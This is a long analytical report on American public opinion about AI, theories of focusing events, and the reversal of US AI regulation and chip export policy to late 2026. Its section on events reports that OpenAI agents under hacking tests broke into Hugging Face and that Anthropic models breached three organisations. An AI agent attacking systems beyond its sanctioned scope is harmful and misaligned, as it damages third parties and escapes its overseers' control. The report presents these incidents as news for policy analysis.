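| Politico/Public First | Should AI development pause or continue? | 48% pause, 31% continue |

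Support shrinks as the proposal becomes more drastic. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that very few of the 2,051 adults it surveyed with YouGov wanted to stop AI altogether. Most wanted AI to slow down, but most also said that the United States must develop it faster than China. They may have meant that both countries should slow down while America stays ahead, but a government would find it hard to do this alone.

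Most polls mention no trade-offs, so respondents can support every goal. About eight in ten AP-NORC respondents considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Most also wanted economic growth, according to AP's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). In Georgia, nearly seven in ten likely voters told a poll for The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) that the government should do more to regulate AI, but the alternative was to let companies regulate themselves. The Reuters/Ipsos poll did include a trade-off, and 73 percent chose developing AI safely, while 23 percent chose staying ahead of the rest of the world. But the question did not specify how large a lead was at stake or what would have to be given up for safety.

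Some respondents also tend to agree with whatever a pollster proposes, especially on subjects they have thought little about. Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things* (2025) reports an October 2025 YouGov poll for Yahoo that asked 1,770 adults how likely various futures were. Sixty-one percent thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, and 63 percent thought it likely that AI would become too intellectually advanced for people to control, so at least 24 percent called both likely. The two beliefs don't contradict each other, but few people who had considered them together would hold both. This makes it hard to interpret the poll's finding that 53 percent thought AI would probably destroy humanity. Pollsters can reduce this problem by giving half of the sample the opposite statement, or by asking people to choose between two statements.

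"Concern about AI" also covers different fears, including losing a job and losing control of the machines. Pew's question about daily life does not mention frontier models. When the ABC poll asked about separate dangers, 73 percent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems and 65 percent a high risk of it eliminating many jobs, compared with the 33 percent for extinction. People often hold these fears together. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whom AP interviewed, named losing his job to self-driving trucks as his main worry, then brought up the film *Terminator*. But a government would need different policies to address them, such as retraining drivers for the first and testing models for the second. Two-thirds of the ABC sample said that the federal government was doing too little to regulate AI, but officials cannot tell from this which kind of regulation people want.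 Americans were also divided in 2025 over whether the United States would regulate AI effectively, with 44 percent trusting it to do so and 47 percent having little or no trust, according to *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025).

Groups that campaign on AI commission their own polls. In a 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, which advocates regulation, 72 percent of respondents preferred to slow AI down and 8 percent to speed it up. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, published a poll in 2025 in which 64 percent said that superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe, or should never be developed. Campaign groups choose the questions and decide which results to publish, so their percentages are weak evidence of how strong a policy the public would accept. The samples may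 still be sound, and independent polls show the same direction of opinion.

### Other countries

The United States is among the countries most worried about AI. When Pew surveyed 25 countries in 2025, 34 percent of people in the median country were more concerned than excited, and 42 percent felt both equally (cited in Tech Brew, 2025). About half of people in the United States and Italy were mostly concerned, compared with 16 percent in South Korea. Concern was also lower in many of the other countries (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026). This was a single survey, so it can't show whether opinion abroad has changed.

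In Ipsos surveys of about 30 countries, the average share of people who said that products and services using AI made them nervous rose from 39 percent in the survey published in 2022 to 52 percent in 2023, and was 50 percent in 2024. The set of countries changed slightly between rounds, and in poorer countries Ipsos' online panels reach mostly urban and educated people. The British government's tracker of attitudes to data and AI also recorded growing pessimism in 2023, when people commonly described AI with words such as "scary" and "worry". Concern rose at about the same time in several countries, so American party politics is unlikely to be the cause.

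Public worry is also a poor guide to which governments regulate. South Korea's legislature passed a broad AI law in December 2024, although South Koreans were the least worried public in Pew's survey. The American government revoked its main executive order on AI a month later.

### How much does AI matter to voters?

The polls so far measure the direction of opinion (which side people take), not its salience (how much the issue matters to them relative to other issues). Someone can firmly believe that AI is developing too fast and still choose a candidate based on the price of petrol.

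AI barely featured in American elections before 2025. Pew's list of ten issues for the 2024 presidential election left it out, which at least shows that the pollsters didn't expect it to matter much. AP's *In Election 2025, the economy's still the main thing* (2025) reported that voters in New Jersey, Virginia and New York City that November named the economy, taxes or the cost of living as their top issue, while smaller shares chose health care, immigration or crime. AI did have an indirect effect through electricity bills. In Georgia, Democrats defeated two Republican members of the commission that regulates utilities, after a campaign about rising bills and data centres' power use. AP's *Voters' Anger at High Electricity Bills and Data Centers* (2025) predicted that the same argument would spread to the midterms.

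By autumn 2026 AI had become an issue of middling importance to voters. In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), 44 percent of registered voters called AI very important to their vote, which put it eleventh of 16 issues, just behind abortion and gun policy. The economy led with 84 percent. AI came ninth among supporters of Democratic candidates, at 54 percent, and twelfth among supporters of Republicans, at 34 percent. The economy, health care and the war with Iran topped Gallup's ranking at the end of October (Saad, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, 2026).

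The AP Voter Poll, which surveyed about 80,000 voters in the 3 November elections, had similar results. About four in ten named the economy as the country's top issue, and roughly three in ten named the state of democracy. About half said the cost of living was "crucial" to their vote for Congress, and about half said the same of government corruption. A smaller share said so of AI data centres, according to Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026).

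CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that data centres were a "major factor" for over half of voters, which seems to give AI more weight. But voters call many things a major factor, and about nine in ten said the same of government corruption, according to CBS News' main exit poll results page (2026). CBS also helped commission the AP Voter Poll, so the two sets of results may not be independent.

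Opposition to data centres is also an imperfect measure of how much voters care about frontier models. CBS found that people who expected AI to do more harm than good tended to oppose having a data centre nearby. According to Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026), only 8 percent of opponents knew of one near their home. This suggests that some of them object to AI in general. But Annenberg found that opposition to local data centres rose while views of AI stayed the same, so concerns about electricity, water and land must account for some of the opposition too.

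### Can opinion constrain a government if few people vote on it?

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper argued in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2010) that organised business usually gets its way on issues that most voters ignore, and loses much of this advantage once voters pay attention. The American reversal of 2025 fits his argument, since the administration relaxed AI policy when half the public was mostly concerned about AI but few people voted on the subject.

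Politicians may still worry about opinions that voters have not yet acted on, which the political scientist V. O. Key called latent opinion. He thought officials try to guess what would anger the public if it noticed. In the summer of 2025, when voters still paid little attention to AI, 99 senators voted to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Fear of voters may have influenced them, but state officials of both parties had also lobbied hard against the ban.

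Trump has had little reason to fear his most loyal voters on AI. In the ABC poll, two-thirds of Americans disapproved of his handling of it, but 80 percent of "MAGA" Republicans, those who identify with his movement, approved, compared with only about half of other Republicans. Democrats have not gained much from the disapproval. The public preferred them to Republicans on AI by 26 to 19 percent, and 49 percent trusted neither party. Voters who want stricter rules but trust neither party to write them have no obvious way to vote for such rules.

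Voters put more pressure on politicians over data centres. In Pew's survey, 61 percent of registered voters said they dislike leaders who support building data centres nearby, and 8 percent said they like such leaders. Sherrod Brown, elected to the Senate from Ohio, and Gina Hinojosa, elected governor of Texas, both made data centres central to their campaigns. Their victories give other candidates a reason to copy them, although the president's unpopularity helped Democrats generally. But a government could respond to this pressure by making technology companies pay for their own electricity, and still not test any frontier models.

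## Which events changed minds, and how can we tell?

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that performed nearly as well as the best American ones. American politicians soon cited it as a reason to build AI faster and regulate it less. But President Trump revoked President Biden's main executive order on AI the same day, a week before investors panicked about R1, so R1 can't have caused the revocation. People often credit an event with causing a policy that was already under way. To show that an event changed minds, it helps to know what the same people thought beforehand and what else was happening at the time.

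### Three theories of how events move politics

The economist Anthony Downs (1972) thought that public attention to a problem rises and falls in a regular cycle of five stages. At first only some experts and interest groups are alarmed. Then a dramatic event alarms the public too, and people are briefly confident that society can solve the problem. In the third stage they realise that a solution would be expensive and would take something away from people who benefit from the status quo. Many then become discouraged or bored, and a newer problem takes their attention. In the last stage the old problem attracts only occasional interest, but the agencies and programmes created during the alarm usually survive, according to the extracts from Downs's essay in *Issue-attention cycle* (2018). His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, an anti-poverty agency, but the government replaced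 it three years after he wrote.

*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested the theory on 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 when the US government created, replaced or abolished one of its organisations. In most policy areas, this activity clearly peaked while public concern was highest or just afterwards. It then fell, but not to its old level. In five areas, including defence and welfare, activity was on average 66 percent higher after the peak decade than before it, though the federal government was also growing, which may explain part of the difference. After a peak, the government often replaced an organisation with a new one that dealt with a similar problem. Similarly, the Trump administration renamed the American safety institute rather than abolishing it.

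The political scientist John Kingdon thought that attention alone rarely changes policy. *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) explains that he described problems, proposals and politics as three separate "streams". Major change becomes possible when the three meet in a "window of opportunity", when people are paying attention to a problem, a workable proposal exists, and politicians have a reason to adopt it. Because good proposals take years to develop and attention can move on within weeks, advocates prepare a solution first and wait for a problem they can attach it to.

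The political scientist Thomas Birkland studied focusing events, which are one way that windows open. He defines a focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, that harms a particular place or community or shows that harm is possible, and that policymakers and the public learn of at almost the same time (quoted in DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021, *During Disaster*). Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, adds that interest groups often compete afterwards, some to widen the issue and others to contain it. He is more hopeful than Downs about what remains after attention fades. The Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989, for example, broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to a law that changed how companies and the government prevent and clean up spills.

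| | When policy changes | Who gains | How long attention lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Downs** | Early, before people notice the cost | Reformers at first, then those who benefit from existing arrangements | Briefly, with occasional revivals |
| **Kingdon** | When a problem, a proposal and willing politicians coincide | People who had a proposal ready | Until the window closes, usually before anyone has used it |
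| **Birkland** | Mostly within about two years of the event, if at all | Whichever groups organise best around the event | Often briefly, though new laws and institutions can last |

All three theories are easier to apply after an event than before it. Cairney and Zahariadis ask whether anyone can make Kingdon's streams more precise than a metaphor. Birkland (2019) concedes in a conference draft, *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, that researchers can't tell how much an event focused attention until they have seen its effects.

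### Five events since 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and more than a million people tried it within five days. Over the next year AI researchers brought forward their forecasts for advanced AI, and Hinton and Bengio became much more worried about the danger. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of local officials who wanted the government to regulate AI also rose, from 56 percent in spring 2022 to 74 percent a year later, among about 500 respondents each time. Among Republicans it rose from 43 to 68 percent. The share who expected AI's overall effect to be negative rose from 35 to 55 percent.

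ChatGPT may have caused only part of this. Pew's survey about two weeks after the release found almost no rise in concern. Public worry grew over the following months, when OpenAI also released GPT-4, researchers signed the pause letter and Hinton left Google. Hatz and colleagues say they can't rule out other influences. Some of the effects have lasted. European legislators were already negotiating the AI Act when ChatGPT appeared, and they added a chapter on general-purpose models that is still law. But Congress never adopted the licensing that two senators proposed in 2023.

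DeepSeek's R1 mostly gave people new arguments for what they already wanted. On 27 January 2025 the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value as investors feared that companies would need fewer expensive chips. Trump called R1 a wake-up call for American industry. In February Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, as Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* recalls. But the Republicans had already promised to repeal Biden's order in their July 2024 platform. OpenAI cited DeepSeek in March when it asked the White House to override state AI laws, but it had already argued for federal rules over state ones during the fight about SB 1047. Amodei, who already supported limits on chip exports to China, argued that R1 made them more important. The argument that America must not let China win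 has lasted much longer than the fall in Nvidia's share price, which recovered within months.

There is little evidence that GPT-5 changed any policymaker's position. It probably did more to reassure people who already doubted the risk than to persuade anyone else. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, wrote within days of its release in August 2025 that predictions of a rapid takeoff had been wrong, but he was already a critic of "doomers". Two weeks before the release, the administration had published its plan to speed up AI development. Less than two months after the release, Governor Newsom of California signed SB 53, which requires frontier developers to publish their safety plans. Much of the disappointment with GPT-5 came from high expectations. METR, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete, found that GPT-5 continued the earlier trend.

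The clearest change of position followed Mythos, a model that Anthropic made available to only a small number of companies in April 2026 because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. When Anthropic wanted to expand access from roughly 50 companies to 120, the White House objected, partly on security grounds. Within weeks, Trump officials who had mocked safety concerns were discussing a government review of new models before release. Google, Microsoft and xAI said they would give the government early access to their new models.

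Platformer, whose author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, credits Mythos with the change. It also mentions other possible causes: Sacks had recently left his post, and the public backlash against data centres was putting Trump at odds with his own supporters. The administration's views had not changed completely, since only the month before, its officials had been pressing Republican legislators in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or drop AI safety bills. Their interest in oversight has so far lasted longer than any particular measure. The June order against Anthropic's next models, for example, lasted 18 days.

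The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, comes closest to Birkland's definition of a focusing event. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the company's systems during a test of their hacking ability. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible. At the end of July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. METR reported in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

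Company leaders changed position most visibly after these disclosures. According to Reuters, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules on 9 September. In 2025, Altman had opposed mandatory approval before release, though mandatory rules need not include it. The company still had an interest in a national law, which could replace the state laws it disliked. Public opinion hardly moved in the few polls that repeated a question. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and the midterm campaign fell in the same weeks, so the effect of the attack is hard to separate from theirs. It is also too early to say whether the effect will last, by Birkland's measure of about two years.

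### What can counts and experiments establish?

An independent analysis posted online tried to measure what drove AI regulation between 2015 and 2025. It combined the volume and tone of news articles in GDELT, a database of world news, with Google search data and a hand-compiled list of regulatory events. The number of regulatory events rose from 0.15 a month before ChatGPT to 1.00 a month afterwards. News coverage of AI was unusually positive at the time, so the rise did not follow a wave of frightening headlines. Adding the number of news articles to the search data did not improve predictions of regulation.

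Searches and coverage rose together, and the analysis tested which came first. More searches predicted more positive coverage (p = 0.006), but positive coverage did not predict more searches (p = 0.905). A p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real relationship, so the first result is hard to attribute to chance and the second is no evidence of a link. Journalists seem to have followed the public's interest more than they created it. They may still influence politicians in ways that searches can't measure. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a study of Sweden after ChatGPT, cites earlier research in which politics and editors' choices influence each other.

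The analysis could not establish that public attention causes regulation, because the technology, the news and the laws were all growing together, and there is no comparison case without ChatGPT. It also uses few regulatory events, only about 14 in the nearly eight years before ChatGPT (0.15 a month) and about 37 in the three years after, so different choices about what to include could make the increase look much larger or smaller. The list covered regulatory events of any kind, so a higher count doesn't necessarily mean stricter rules. Not every law that followed ChatGPT began with it, since the European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021.

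Survey experiments deal with this last problem by randomly assigning what people see. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, in which different groups saw headlines about catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits. People who read about catastrophe became more concerned about it, and they remained just as worried about present harms. Given the random assignment, the headlines must have caused the difference. The results also contradict the claim that talk of extinction distracts the public from harms that are already happening, at least in the short term.

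*Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) cites studies in which support for regulation tends to rise when people learn of specific risks, such as discrimination in automated decisions. It also finds that political ideology and trust in institutions affect whether people see regulation as protection or a burden. But reading a headline in a survey differs from living through months of news in which politicians and companies dispute what an event means. These experiments also provide little evidence about legislators, who rarely take part in them.

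Another method compares people who answered a survey just before an event with similar people who answered it just after. Muñoz, Falcó-Gimeno and Hernández describe the method and its pitfalls in *Unexpected Event during Survey Design* (2020). The method works best if nobody expected the event and nothing else important happened that week. Pew's 2026 survey ended too early to measure the effect of the attack on Hugging Face this way.

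Share prices come closer to what researchers need because they change every minute. They are good evidence that R1 changed investors' expectations within a day. No similar record exists for what officials believe, so researchers have to rely on speeches, leaks and a few surveys.

### Why did DeepSeek encourage speed and Mythos oversight?

The same administration was in office for both events, so a change of party can't explain the difference. The simplest explanation is that the events posed different problems. R1 showed that a foreign rival was catching up, and an obvious response is to go faster. Mythos showed that an American model could find ways into American computer systems, and building the next model faster would not fix those weaknesses. Officials could also negotiate with Anthropic but had no control over DeepSeek.

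But the administration could have had the same aim in both cases, to keep the United States ahead of its rivals and safe from them. Platformer reports that the National Security Agency used Mythos to look for flaws in Microsoft products. Officials who did this had clearly changed their estimate of what AI could do, but their priorities may have stayed the same. If DeepSeek had built something like Mythos first, the administration might have responded with both more testing and more speed.

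Kingdon would look at which proposals were ready. Trump's team took office in January 2025 with a promise to repeal Biden's order, and after R1 they could present deregulation as an answer to China. In 2026 the government already had a safety institute able to test models, so it could offer pre-release reviews without building a new agency. Without the institute, officials might have been just as alarmed by Mythos but less able to respond. Sacks's departure may also have mattered, because he had strongly opposed this kind of oversight. The public record isn't enough to separate the effect of Mythos from the effect of his departure.

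The five events don't show that more harmful events change more minds. ChatGPT was popular because people found it useful, yet concern rose broadly after its release. Within weeks, the limited release of Mythos changed what federal officials said, before anyone had used the model in a known disaster. A scientific breakthrough may not be enough to prompt regulation. The 2015–2025 analysis found no direct regulatory response to AlphaGo, which beat a world-class Go champion in 2016.

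It may matter more whether an event concerns something a group already cares about or is responsible for. Investors responded to R1 because they owned chip companies, and officials responded to Mythos because they had to protect government networks. OpenAI's leaders had to explain why their own agents had attacked another company. This would also explain why the public reacted more to ChatGPT, which people could use themselves, than to an attack on a company many had never heard of. But there is only one example of each kind of event, and a second foreign breakthrough or a second incident could turn out differently.

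### Would a warning shot produce good policy?

Many people who worry about AI expect a "warning shot", an event that reveals the danger before it is too late to prevent something worse. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* lists what such an event would need. It would have to come early enough, happen suddenly, and be vivid and surprising. People would also have to blame AI for it and turn against further AI development, and somebody would need to have a suitable policy ready. The paper concludes that an event meeting all these conditions may well never happen, so governments should not wait for one.

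Even a pandemic caused with the help of AI might not change AI policy. Scientists still dispute the origin of Covid-19, and they might find it even harder to show that an AI model had helped somebody design a virus. Governments would probably also want more AI to help develop treatments. It can also be unclear whether AI played a part in a cyberattack. In July 2026, the same month as the attack on Hugging Face, hackers disrupted water utilities in Minnesota, but nobody has confirmed whether they used AI. When AI clearly plays a part, companies can argue that defenders need better AI too. The response to Mythos partly followed this reasoning, with some officials trying to get more agencies access to it while others worked on oversight.

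The authors want governments to halt development of more capable general AI, so they count a response as successful only if it restrains development enough to reduce the risk of extinction. Mythos failed as a warning shot by that standard. Someone who wanted the government to test models before release could reasonably call it a success, although many of the new arrangements were voluntary.

A deeper objection is that people interpret events through what they already believe. Elmore argues in *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* that a warning shot works only if people know in advance that such an event would confirm that AI is dangerous, recognise it quickly, and see what to do next. Elmore thinks ChatGPT met the first condition because almost everyone had believed that computers could not talk like that. Birkland had assumed that a real event at a definite time and place would leave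 less room for argument about the underlying problem. In his 2019 draft, he instead thinks that large events become symbols, and that people give them whatever meaning best serves their own aims.

Covid-19 is a discouraging example. A comment on *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, who complained that many Americans refused vaccines after the pandemic. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* argues that people may be less able to hear a warning now because the quality of public information has declined.

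The AI record gives this objection a good deal of support. Investors, Vance and Amodei each drew a different lesson from R1. Between 2023 and 2026 Democrats became more worried about AI and Republicans less worried, though both lived through the same events. Neither Zuckerberg nor LeCun joined the alarm of September 2026. But a strong version of the objection, that events only confirm existing beliefs, is false. Hinton abandoned a forecast he had held for years, and some Trump officials came to support a kind of review they had ridiculed. Republican local officials began with more doubts about regulation than Democratic ones, but moved further towards it in 2023.

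A single event may also not be enough to change minds. DeLeo and colleagues cite research in which single disasters tended not to create opportunities for change, while repeated experience of a problem did. The company leaders who called for caution in September 2026 had seen Mythos, the attack on Hugging Face and several disclosures within six months. If repeated experience is what matters, there may be no single event that changed their minds.

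Even if an event changes minds, the policy that follows may be poor. DeLeo and colleagues point out that many laws passed after disasters just give more money to existing programmes, so a new law doesn't prove that a government has learned anything. After school shootings in the United States, policy often stays the same despite intense attention, because opposing groups compete to define the problem. The blogger gabsherm argues in *The Pre-Positioning Problem* that the content of an emergency law depends almost entirely on who already has a written proposal and the trust of legislators. The essay offers this as a hypothesis to test, supported by a few cases chosen from finance and security. It also counts more than 3,500 registered federal lobbyists on AI. If the hypothesis is right, a warning shot could help AI companies get a law they had already drafted passed.

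## How did US policy reverse after the 2024 election?

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, during the first wave of alarm about AI. The order gave federal agencies more than a hundred tasks but placed few duties on companies, most of them reporting requirements. Companies did not need government approval to train or release a model.

### What Biden's order required

The main duty fell on companies developing, or intending to develop, "dual-use foundation models", powerful general-purpose models that could also threaten security. Under the text in the Federal Register (2023), these companies had to keep the government informed about the training they were doing or planning, who held the model's weights, and how they protected the training and the weights. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do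 harm. Until NIST wrote guidance on such tests, companies had to report the results of any tests they had already run on certain dangers, such as making biological weapons easier to build or finding and exploiting flaws in software, so a company that had run none had no results to report.

The duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's compute threshold, or more than 10^23 if they were trained mainly on biological sequence data. The Commerce Department could change these figures. Anyone with a computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second also had to report its location and total computing power. At its theoretical top speed, a cluster of that size would perform 10^26 operations in less than twelve days.

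Biden based these duties on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. Critics said he was stretching the law. He used a second law, on economic emergencies, to have the Commerce Department propose rules requiring cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines.

Most of the order's tasks for agencies involved testing and guidance. NIST had 270 days to write guidelines for developing AI safely. The Energy Department had the same time to plan tools for checking whether models could help someone make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. Regulators of critical infrastructure, such as power and water, had to assess the risks from AI every year, and Homeland Security had to set up an advisory board.

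The White House said that by October 2024 agencies had completed every task due in the first year. Commerce had started to require reports from developers, NIST had published its guidance on generative AI, and the advisory board had met. Commerce also proposed two rules that would have made the reporting permanent, one for cloud companies in January 2024 and one for regular reports by developers that September, but it finalised neither.

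President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden had signed it. *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119* cites section 2(ggg) of Trump's order for the revocation, which makes Biden's order the 59th item on a list of Biden's actions that Trump cancelled together.

### What replaced it

Three days later Trump signed an order (Federal Register, 2025) directing officials to review everything that agencies had done under Biden's order and to write an action plan. It did not change developers' legal obligations, because the revocation had already ended their duty to report. The stated aim did change, from "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI under Biden to American dominance under Trump.

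House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill, which needed only a simple majority in the Senate. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, and states kept legislating. They enacted 131 AI laws in 2025 out of 1,134 bills, according to an industry count in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

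The AI Action Plan followed on 23 July. Its recommendations had no legal force, but Trump signed orders with it that bound federal agencies. Hendrix and Lennett (2026), in *Timeline of Trump White House Actions and Statements on Artificial Intelligence*, describe an order against "woke" AI, which limited which language models agencies could buy, and an order to speed up data-centre permits. The plan was framed around winning a race, but it also recommended that the safety institute test frontier models for national security risks.

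On 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365 against state regulation of AI. The order struck down no state law, although Hendrix and Lennett list it as a framework that pre-empts most state rules. It told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and it cut off states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband fund. These legal changes affected the Justice Department's work and the states' funding, but not what AI companies had to do.

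The administration could also pressure states without changing any law. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, proposed a bill requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. A state House committee approved it without dissent. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the leader of the state senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that Fiefia later beat a sitting state senator in the Republican primary by more than two to one. Connecticut's governor, a Democrat, signed a broad AI law that spring although the technology industry had asked him to veto it.

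Some members of Congress tried to override state laws by statute. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would have overridden them for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). By November Trahan was rewriting their later bill, the FRONTIER Act, so that stricter state laws would stay in force.

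### What ended, lapsed and continued

| Part of Biden's policy | What happened to it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on large models and computing clusters | Trump revoked the order that required them | Ended |
| Homeland Security's AI advisory board | The department dismissed the members of all its advisory committees in January 2025 | Ended |
| Reports by cloud companies on foreign customers | Commerce never finished the rule | Lapsed |
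| NIST's guidance for developers | It remained available and voluntary | Continued |
| Voluntary testing by the safety institute | The institute kept testing under a new name | Continued |
| Rules for agencies' own use of AI | Trump's budget office replaced them in April 2025 but kept extra checks on high-impact uses | Continued in part |
| Faster construction of data centres | Trump replaced Biden's order of January 2025 with his own in July | Continued |

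This was a reversal because Trump withdrew the main duty on frontier developers and changed the policy's aim. Some parts of the policy continued, but they were mostly voluntary for companies or concerned the government itself, so companies had little reason to object to them.

### Chip exports to China

On chip exports, most of the decisions Trump reversed were his own. He kept most of the controls Biden introduced in October 2022 on China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them (The Korea Times, *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit*, 2026).

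Trump did drop Biden's last addition, the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended licensing to the whole world. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes three groups of countries. Exporters could ship chips to 18 allies without a licence. Commerce would normally approve licences for many other countries, up to a national cap, and would normally refuse them for the most sensitive ones. The rule also controlled the weights of closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private) trained with at least 10^26 operations, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025).

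When BIS gave up enforcing the rule in May 2025, it had no replacement ready. Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the best American chips, but they could apparently rent time on them in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore. BIS did not act against this until November 2026, when it claimed that such rentals had been illegal since 2023, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts. BIS had previously advised that selling computing capacity as a service fell outside its rules. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the new rule a significant shift in policy. It also points to a split within the government, since BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule.

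Trump's officials reversed themselves faster over the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to be just weak enough to export to China. They stopped its sale there in April 2025 and agreed in July to allow it again. In August, Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of the revenue from those sales.

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell approved Chinese customers the H200, a much more powerful chip. In January 2026 BIS issued a rule under which it would review each licence application for such chips individually, instead of refusing by default. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. A company's shipments to China could not exceed half of what it sold to American customers for use in the United States. The chips had to pass independent tests in the United States, where the government collected a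 25 percent tariff on them.

By 11 May 2026 BIS had approved exports of 879,868 of these Nvidia chips and similar AMD chips, about a quarter of the number requested. The approvals included 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to WFTV's *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). None had shipped by then. The Chinese government was also restricting imports to encourage companies to buy Chinese chips, and about 600,000 H200s ended up held in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland.

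In November 2026 Nvidia stopped shipping the H200 to China without explaining why. The US government still allowed Nvidia to sell the H20 and H200 to vetted Chinese companies, but not its newer Blackwell and Rubin chips, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said older chips needed no further restrictions. Trump suggested he might allow Blackwell sales in two or three years, when better chips would be available, as CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports.

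Congress was moving towards stricter export controls. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the new pressure to a scandal about Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and a former executive of Megaspeed, a data-centre company. The government was investigating Megaspeed over chips diverted to China. On 3 December the last committee chairman whose consent was needed agreed to add three bills on chip exports to the annual defence bill.

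### Rearranged or abandoned?

Alondra Nelson, who was acting head of Biden's White House science office, argues in *The mirage of AI deregulation* (2026) that it is misleading to call Trump's approach deregulation. She describes it as one of the most interventionist approaches to technology in a generation. She says the government's tools for shaping AI include investment in private companies, immigration controls, research funding and attempts to override state laws.

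The chip deals support her argument, because the government intervenes in the market when it decides which Chinese companies may buy a chip, how many they may have and what share of the money it will take. In August 2025 it took a stake of about 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel. Nelson also complains that these tools leave decisions to officials' discretion, with little public accountability. For example, officials barred the H20 and allowed it again within about three months, without a vote in Congress.

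But none of this replaced what Biden's order had required of developers. Selling fewer chips to China may slow dangerous work there, but it doesn't help the American government learn what an American company's next model can do. Nelson herself accepts that Trump rescinded Biden's safety policies. People who say he abandoned safety policy are right about compulsory reporting but not about testing, which the safety institute continued with companies that agreed to it. In 2025 the federal government was regulating much of the AI industry but requiring almost nothing from frontier developers on safety.

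### Why did policy reverse?

The Republican platform had promised to revoke Biden's order, so the change of party is the best explanation for the revocation. It explains the chip decisions much less well, because the same president made and reversed them. Support for regulation also didn't split strictly along party lines before the election. The leading Democrats who opposed SB 1047 argued that it would harm innovation, as AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* notes. A Democratic president would probably have kept Biden's order but might not have gone much further.

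Lobbying probably mattered most for chips. Huang pressed Trump for months before the H200 decision. In 2025 Nvidia also led a campaign, with White House support, to remove from the defence bill a measure that would have given American buyers first claim on AI chips. The measure's sponsor, the Republican senator Jim Banks, said that Nvidia had spent $5 million fighting it, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Technology companies had less success with the moratorium, which needed a Senate majority rather than just the president's agreement.

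The administration also had a strategic reason to allow sales. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports officials' worry that bans were encouraging Chinese companies such as Huawei to develop their own chips. They hoped that selling China older American chips would slow this while the United States kept the best ones. A forecast in The Korea Times still showed foreign suppliers' share of China's AI server market falling from 34 percent in 2025 to 21 percent in 2026. That fits the officials' worry, but it also suggests that allowing exports could not achieve much while the Chinese government limited imports. Competition with China can't explain the direction of policy by itself, because people used it to justify both banning the chips and selling them.

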